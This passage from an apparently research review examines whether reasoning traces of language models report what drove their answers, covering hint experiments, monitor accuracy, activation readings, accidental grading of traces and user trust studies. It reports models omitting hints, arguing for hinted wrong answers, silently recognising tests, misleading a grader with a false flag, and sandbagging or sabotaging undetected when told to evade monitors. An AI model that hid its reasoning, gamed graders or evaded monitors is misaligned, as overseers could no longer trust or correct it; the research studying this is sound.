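| Train on corrupted traces | Control of training | No, Valmeekam and colleagues trained their own models |

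A summary can't replace the raw trace in any of the last four experiments. Resampling from a summary tests how the model continues a different text, and counting the words in a summary measures the summariser's output. The first experiment is also becoming harder to run, because developers can't turn thinking off on several of the newest Claude models. With closed models, outsiders can mostly only change the prompt and the effort setting, or study accidents such as the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

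The findings about filler generalize best, because separate groups got similar results from closed and open-weight models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* found that filler greatly helped the most capable closed models on questions that chain several facts together. On questions with three links, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34%, according to Brauer and colleagues. Some of the evidence that too much thinking can hurt performance also comes from closed models, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

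I would be more cautious about the results on which sentences matter. Bogdan and colleagues' main analysis and Choi and colleagues' main results come from R1-Distill models, which learnt their traces by imitating R1. Wang and Reid found that this family responds to length differently from almost every other reasoning model. The models are also small, and most of the problems came from mathematics. Some sentences in a closed model's trace probably matter far more than others. The developers could use their raw traces to check within days whether these are the plans and changes of mind, as in the binary problem, but outsiders can't check at all.

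## Tests of whether traces report what drove the answer

Cutting or rewriting a trace can show which parts of it the answer depends on, but not whether something the trace never mentions also influenced the answer. Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence in the question, so they know what the trace should mention. The results matter most for alignment research, because a laboratory that hopes to catch cheating or deception by reading traces needs to know how much the traces leave out.

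### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The usual version for reasoning models has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
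4. Read the traces from those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and 50 of the 200 corresponding traces acknowledge the hint, $F$ is 25%. $F$ excludes the other 800 cases because the hint may have had no effect on them.

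Anthropic reported that same figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, averaged over several kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. Some hints were neutral, like the professor's opinion or a line of fake metadata containing the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found. Claude acknowledged these more worrying hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

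Anthropic suspected that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace. It trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, where a trace is more useful, and repeated the test during training. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

In a further experiment, the company rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learnt to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in their traces less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer there. In Anthropic's example, a model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk and is given a hint that points to fish. Its trace contains a long argument for fish and no mention of the hint.

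Anthropic acknowledged limits to these tests. Exam questions don't normally contain hints, the company tested models from only two developers, and multiple-choice quizzes are unlike most real work. It also said that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. Later experiments have supported this last point more than the others.

### Newer models and different judges

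*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, most of them much newer than R1. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted option. He classified the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read each trace and decided whether it relied on the hint to reach the answer. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining traces. The table gives the faithfulness rate in per cent for seven of the models and for all 12 together.

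| Model | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All twelve models | 82.6 | 69.7 |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by one method and first by the other.

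Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 found one in only 53.9%. In its trace, a model might mention the professor's opinion, work through the question and reach the same answer as if independently. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends partly on the definition. Young compared his automatic judges with each other but not with human readers, so we don't know which was more accurate.

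Some patterns depend less on the exact percentages. Faithfulness had almost no relation to a model's size, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by 25 points. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, faithfulness was lowest (35.5%) when models were told they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and highest (79.4%) when they were told the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. This pattern would help with detecting cheating, but R1 showed the opposite tendency in Anthropic's tests.

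*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. On hints about unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. A reasoning model's low score can therefore be a large improvement over the earlier model's. In 67% to 76% of cases, the model kept its correct answer despite the hint, and many models failed to mention the hint in these cases too. If models often leave out hints that didn't change their answers, then failing to mention a hint is weaker evidence of concealment.

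### What an omission proves

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a trace leaves out a hint. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating traces as explanations, and estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did so. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did. A trace does harm if it persuades a doctor to accept a diagnosis by citing the right symptoms when the model was actually following a remark in the referral letter.

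The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects to reading too much into the early experiments. It describes Turpin and colleagues as testing a naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. Their results refute that picture, because the answer changed with a feature that no trace mentioned. But few people would expect the picture to be right, since a transformer can attend to the question while it writes the answer, which lets an easy cue affect the answer directly. The results don't show that the trace had no effect or that its contents are false.

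Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran the hint experiment on three small open-weight models, and the standard measure labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced the whole of one of these traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. They also altered the model's parameters so that it unlearnt a single step of its trace. For one of the models, at least half the traces they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

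These tests show that the trace mattered, which is a different thing from showing that it reported what mattered. A trace that argues for fish because of a hidden hint would pass the first test if the model needed the argument to settle on fish. Zaman and Srivastava do show that this can happen. Write $q$ for the question, $z$ for a trace written without the hint, $z_h$ for a trace written with it, and $a_h$ for the hinted answer. In its simplest form, the part of the hint's influence that passes through the trace is

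$$P(a_h \mid q, z_h) - P(a_h \mid q, z)$$

Neither term includes the hint, so any difference must come from the trace. They found that hints could influence the answer this way even when the trace never mentioned them. The written argument can therefore cause the answer without showing why the model made that argument. A reader who checks the argument about fish may find the error, but won't learn about the hint.

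Their claim that many omissions are mere incompleteness is harder to accept. They sampled up to 128 traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$, though it stayed below 0.5 for the two other models. But the measure makes rare events look common. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces scores

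$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Someone who reads a single trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Drawing more samples hardly helped for hints in metadata or visual markings. Zaman and Srivastava seem right to conclude that omitting the hint doesn't by itself prove a trace unfaithful, and they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

### When the model needs its trace

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether traces become more informative as clues get harder. The test draws on the theory of sequential computation. A model needs to put some of its working into the trace only if it can't use the clue within a single run of its layers.

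METR first repeated Anthropic's original test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got matching results. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions, where a model can reach the hinted option by guessing, with hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so if the model solved one after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

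The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One was a fake record of a software change, which gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR asked the model to solve just the clue, without writing anything first. METR classed a clue as trivial if the model assigned the clue's solution a probability of at least 99%, and as requiring a trace if that probability was 1% or less. The three clues METR took from Anthropic were trivial for every model tested.

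METR scored the traces by two standards. A trace meets the strict standard if the model acknowledges in it that it used a clue. A trace also meets the relaxed standard if it shows every major step from the clue to the answer, whatever source the model gives for those steps. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes "In a dream I saw I was supposed to multiply 8 and 2", then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace fails the strict standard because the model falsely credits a dream instead of the clue, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows both steps of the calculation.

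Models were unreliable by the strict standard even on hard clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed standard when they needed the trace. METR found three attempts, out of 21,272 with such clues, in which the model had plausibly neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

It also tested monitorability directly, by asking whether OpenAI's o3 could tell that a model had used a clue. The o3 model saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt or the clue. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were trivial, which models often failed to acknowledge using. Presumably a trace looks suspicious when it reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it, even if it doesn't mention the clue.

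OpenAI's researchers summarise results like these in a single score, g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases caught by the share of innocent cases cleared. METR's reader scores 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for this score and most of the datasets OpenAI uses to test monitorability.

When misbehavior is rare, most of a reader's flags can be wrong even if it has a high score. If a model misbehaves in one attempt out of 1,000, METR's reader would catch almost every real case, but it would also flag about 38 attempts without misbehavior for each real one, so only 2.5% of its flags would be correct. A laboratory could handle this by rereading every flagged trace more carefully, but it would need the raw trace.

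METR's result is the best evidence that traces help with alignment research, but it applies to behaviour that models need to reason about in writing. Complicated sabotage probably requires written planning, while deferring to a user's opinion or recognising a test may not. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues reliably, and this may have encouraged them to write about the clues. The results held up when METR made limited attempts to prompt models into obscuring their reasoning.

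### Reading the activations

Researchers can study what a trace leaves out more directly by examining the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes at each token. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that translates these vectors into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two further copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $e$ in words. The other receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation as $\hat{h}(e)$. Training the two together reduces the average error

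$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(e) \rVert^2\right]$$

An explanation that captures more of the information in the activation allows a more accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, which could make the results misleading. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, even though it never voiced the suspicion. The figure was 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

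Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained these figures by choosing 50 tokens at random from each transcript and counting the transcript as suspicious if any one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. This rule is sensitive to small errors. If the automatic grader wrongly flagged just one explanation in 200, it would flag about 22% of innocent transcripts, since

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

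Two of the researchers checked the grader by hand on 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time, but this check isn't precise enough to rule out such an error rate. The low figure for real conversations is more reassuring, because the grader would have made mistakes there too. But benchmark questions look more like tests than ordinary chats do, so the grader could make more errors on them.

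The explanations also regularly contain made-up details of the text the model was reading, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. The copy that writes the explanation is itself a language model, so it may recognise a benchmark from information in the activation that the original model never used to recognise it.

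The researchers have some evidence against this interpretation. Making the test scenarios more realistic lowered the measured suspicion. In another experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations that referred to the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers then became much more common, so at least in this case, the explanation described something that affected what the model did.

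The clearest example of a gap between a model's written output and its computation comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to write a program without macros, but it used one and set the variable `No_macro_used=True`. Explanations generated from its activations described misleading the grader, but its written output did not mention this.

Activation readings can't replace traces for routine work, because they take hundreds of tokens to explain the activation at a single token. Anthropic uses them to investigate particular transcripts and tries to confirm the results with other methods. Only the developer can apply them to a closed model, but Anthropic has released the code and trained versions for several open-weight models.

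### Control over the trace and pressure on it

Traces that are informative now may not remain so if models learn to change what they write in a trace without changing what they do. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested this ability by giving 13 reasoning models instructions about the form of their traces, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but still did not follow the instructions.

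Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their traces, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace raised its score slightly. OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring but said it did not know why they were low or whether they would stay low. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is also only a rough stand-in for hiding a bad intention. Even when a model has little control over its trace, the trace can become uninformative if the developer's training rewards the model for how it looks.

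In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally created such a reward. During some reinforcement learning for recent models, the language models that graded each attempt could see its trace as well as its answer. OpenAI found the problem by running a new automated detection system on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence.

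OpenAI argued mainly that seeing the traces made no easily measurable difference to the scores the graders gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about the risk of deploying the affected models.

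The review's remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one trace out of 1,000, and the grader marks down only those attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would affect about 15 attempts per million (the review says 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect a change that small. But a large enough training run could still teach the model not to mention the desire, and OpenAI would lose a possible warning. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed statements of this kind.

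Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Redwood reports that Anthropic's graders had access to the traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood also warns against focusing only on such accidents. Training a model on earlier models' outputs can pass on their traits, and rewarding a model for how its answers look can also change its traces. These effects may well be larger than the effects of accidental grading.

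By September 2026, OpenAI's own measurements had become less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model has more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The full safety report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The news site Forkast gives controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If these scores come from the same kind of test as the earlier study used, Astra's is roughly four times the highest score in that study.

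OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit METR's results, since a model can leave out of its trace only the reasoning it can do without the trace. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on the trace.

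Astra's design may partly explain the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped transformers, which in theory can do more sequential computation before producing any text. The decline could also come from greater capability, since a more capable model can do more within each token. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take looped transformers much further.

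### From raw trace to summary

All these experiments concern the gap between a model's computation and its raw trace. Users of most closed models face a second gap, between the raw trace and the summary they see. Suppose a trace acknowledges an influence with probability $F$, and a summary of such a trace keeps the acknowledgement with probability $s$. If the summary never adds an acknowledgement of its own, a reader sees one with probability

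$$F \times s$$

If $F$ is 75%, roughly Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, and $s$ is 60%, the reader would learn about the influence in 45% of cases. The 60% is invented, because providers don't seem to have published this measurement. Anthropic says only that its summaries keep the key ideas.

A trace of several thousand words may mention a hint in only one sentence. A summariser meant to convey the main line of argument could reasonably drop that sentence, although it may be the one a safety researcher most wants to see. Some omissions are deliberate, since OpenAI recommends that the summariser for gpt-oss block harmful material. Summaries can also contain things the trace did not, if the developer who noticed rude remarks in Gemini's summaries was right.

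The nearest evidence concerns answers, which are also shorter than the trace and meant for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) went back to his 12 models and searched their traces and answers separately for words related to the hint. Among cases where a model had followed a hint, these words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Gpt-oss-120B was an extreme case, with hint-related words in 93% of its traces and none of its 819 answers.

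The true difference between traces and answers may be smaller. Young searched for single words, including "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which often appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. A 2,000-word trace is much more likely to contain one of them than a short answer is. Still, length alone can't easily explain the gpt-oss result, and for most purposes someone who sees only the answer misses much of the evidence.

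This doesn't tell us what a summary would lose, because a second model writes the summary and is given the trace and told to report its contents. Researchers could get a first estimate by taking raw traces from open-weight models that clearly acknowledge a hint, having another model summarise them, and counting how many summaries keep the acknowledgement. Young has published his models' outputs, so the material already exists. But the result would depend on the summariser, and outsiders don't have the ones that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use. Those companies could run the same test on their own summaries without releasing any traces.

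Until they do, a hint experiment on a closed model that returns only summaries can't show whether the model or the summariser left out a hint that the summary doesn't mention. A score from such a test is not comparable with the 25% that Anthropic measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces.

### Who needs to read the raw trace

The laboratories need raw traces most. They train the models, monitor them and decide whether to release them, and only they can compare a closed model's trace with its activations.

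Outside investigators need access to raw traces because the laboratories' results don't always hold up in the same form when others try to reproduce them. METR confirmed Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then showed that harder clues lead to a much more favourable conclusion about traces. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was almost twice Anthropic's. Both checks required the raw text, so outsiders can't run equivalent ones on newer closed models that show them only summaries. The monitorability tests OpenAI released help with open-weight models but are of little use on closed models without the traces.

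Redwood's review shows the limits of what an outside group can establish from information a company chooses to share. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft, discussed the issues with it and added answers to its most important questions. Even so, Redwood wrote that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. The most important missing fact was the amount of reinforcement learning involved, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. An auditor contractually bound to confidentiality could see such figures and the raw traces without making either public.

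Showing traces to the public could damage them as an object of study if it leads a company to train its models to write more presentable ones. Nobody has shown that this has happened. After the accidental grading, Redwood investigated carefully and still could not exclude a small but important effect, which suggests that an effect from public display would also be hard to rule out afterwards. Keeping traces private gives only partial protection, because rewards for pleasant answers can affect traces that customers never see, and both companies accidentally graded traces while keeping the raw text private.

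One argument for public access to traces is that it allows independent testing. A laboratory can choose its outside investigators, limit what they see and stop inviting them, but it has no such control over everyone who reads a public trace. Young tested 12 models without needing anyone's permission. Public readers also bring situations that researchers wouldn't think to test. The hint experiments cover a handful of artificial cues, whereas a user might notice the model deferring to a remark about her employer, or to an opinion she mentioned ten messages earlier. She also has her own claim to that information, because the answer affects her and neither the laboratory nor an auditor is likely to look at her conversation.

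It is unclear how much public reading of traces would add to alignment research. Most users don't read them, and a monitor like METR's can go through far more than volunteers could. Extra readers seem most likely to help with rare and unexpected problems. A company could reduce the risk to the traces by promising not to train on users' reactions to them and letting an auditor check its training records. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard could cover both the promise about training and access to the raw traces that outside investigators need. A company would accept these terms more easily if its competitors had to do the same.

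## User studies: does seeing a trace help people judge an answer?

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave trust as a reason for showing users a model's reasoning. Researchers can test whether that trust is well placed without access to the model's internals, by showing some people an answer with its reasoning and others the answer alone, then comparing how often each group accepts it. Even unfaithful reasoning could help people judge an answer. For example, a trace that never mentions a planted hint could still help a reader if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse reasoning.

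### More trust can help or hurt

A reader who accepts more answers after seeing traces has come to trust the model more. Whether she benefits depends on which extra answers she accepts. Calibrated reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and false trust means accepting wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of answers the AI gets right, $R$ the share of right answers that users accept and $W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of answers users judge correctly is then

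$$\text{accuracy} = rR + (1 - r)(1 - W)$$

In an invented example, users accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without a trace. When they see a trace, they accept 88% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones.

| How often the AI is right | Users' accuracy without a trace | Users' accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 74% | 78.8% |
| 30% of the time | 59% | 55.8% |

The same traces help with the good model and hurt with the bad one. Yet users have hardly become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between $R$ and $W$ is 30 points in both cases. If a trace raises acceptance of right answers by $\Delta R$ and of wrong answers by $\Delta W$, accuracy changes by

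$$r\,\Delta R - (1 - r)\,\Delta W$$

When both increases are 8 points, as here, users gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. We therefore can't learn whether traces helped from a study that measures only trust or agreement. Even when a study measures accuracy, its result depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included. Looking at $R$ and $W$ separately is safer.

### Agreement when the reader knows more than the AI

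Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people on the recruitment site Prolific to act as hiring managers. Candidates had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the participants had to predict whether each one was hired. A formula generated the true outcomes:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{hired})}{P(\text{not hired})} = c + 1.0 \times \text{education} + 1.2 \times \text{experience} + 1.5 \times \text{fit}$$

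where $c$ is a constant. Participants didn't see the formula and had to learn from ten past decisions. They made a prediction alone, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final prediction, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one.

For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality rating. For the next 20, the participants had it, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't. The researchers had chosen the weights so that the AI would do better than people in the first half and worse in the second. Participants should therefore have relied on the AI much less in the second half.

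One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation. Each group had about 250 people.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first half | Agreement with the AI, second half | Rise in accuracy between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
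| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants relied on the AI less once they knew something it didn't, but the drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning. Seeing reasoning raised agreement with the AI by up to 2 points in the first half and by about 4 in the second, when participants had more reason to overrule the AI. Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect, so participants weren't simply impressed by length.

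Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The agreement figures support this, although they don't separate agreement with right and wrong recommendations. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because a group can improve less between halves by finishing worse or by starting better. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, so some of the 3-point difference between the groups with extensive reasoning and none must come from that better start.

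The researchers also shortened and tidied Gemini's reasoning before showing it to participants, to resemble what commercial products display, so the result applies more directly to summaries than to raw traces. The situation is also common, because a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom, or a manager who asks about an employee, usually knows things the model doesn't.

### Raw traces, summaries and arguments

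The raw trace does better in a smaller study that compared it with several alternatives. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from the JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

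The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's raw trace. A third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups saw explanations that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the question and answer alone. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw reasons for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
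|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. Their figures support this for the argument in favour of the answer, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for the raw trace. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and tied with the two-sided explanation for overall accuracy, at 60.4%.

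The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, too, the trace was better than nothing. False trust was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% without any explanation. It was lowest, at 40.9%, with the two-sided explanation. These rates are high partly because half the answers in the study were wrong. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, only about 15% of the answers that trace readers accepted would have been wrong.

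The study is too small to show that traces help. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and could be off by ten points in either direction. Discrimination was 21 points with the raw trace and 6 with no explanation, but even a gap that large could be due to chance. The study also doesn't support the claim that traces make people worse at rejecting wrong answers.

A trace might help someone who can't solve the problem if muddled reasoning warns them that the answer may be wrong. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a raw trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. We calculate from the published figures that the answer was wrong in about 45% of the helpful cases and 56% of the unhelpful ones. Participants therefore treated an unhelpful trace as a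 strong sign of a wrong answer, when it was only a weak one.

Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and others (2025), which found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Summaries may have done worse than raw traces in the table because they left out such inconsistencies, but the samples are too small to tell.

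The ratings of helpfulness are a more serious problem for anyone hoping to learn from a trace how the model works. Participants found the raw trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any format. The argument in favour of the answer had the highest, 83%, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote it without seeing how R1 had reached that answer. People can therefore feel that they understand a model's reasoning after reading text written without access to it.

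The effect also varied with how well people knew the problem. Accuracy was higher with the trace than with the answer alone among people who said they couldn't solve the problem (58.9% versus 46.7%), but lower among those who said they knew the answer immediately (63.6% versus 80%). The second comparison probably rests on few judgements, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who would find the problems too hard.

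With a reliable model, such readers might do best to accept every answer. We can use the formula above to estimate the results if the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. People with the answer alone would have judged 57% of answers correctly, and people with the raw trace 69%. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 80% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real users would presumably adjust to a better model. But it suggests that a trace is most useful to people who can check some of the steps, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

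### Which mistakes readers notice

Readers can use a trace to check an answer only if they notice the trace's errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *Critical or Compliant?*, a study of 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a picture with a short description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

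| Explanation | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when an explanation contained them, but most missed omissions. Removing a step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 points, from 15.5% for sound explanations. An omission is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has to know what should have been there. Some workers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating.

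Omissions are also common outside the experiment. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in explanations that six models wrote for 200 situations, and it found omissions far more often than the other two kinds of error. Automatic checkers also tend to miss omissions. When the same six models looked for the planted errors, they found 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90%, but it also led the checker to report errors in half of the sound explanations.

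People who reported a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as the average for sound explanations. Spotting an error may lower trust, or people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for errors. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Workers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they seem to include the sound ones, and part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions, the errors that people already found hardest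 to see. Raw traces often contain doubts and changes of mind, so a summary that confidently reports only the outcome may get less scrutiny, though the study did not test summaries.

The researchers asked the workers in this study directly whether there was an error. An ordinary user skimming a trace while waiting for an answer would probably notice fewer errors. Every worker also saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

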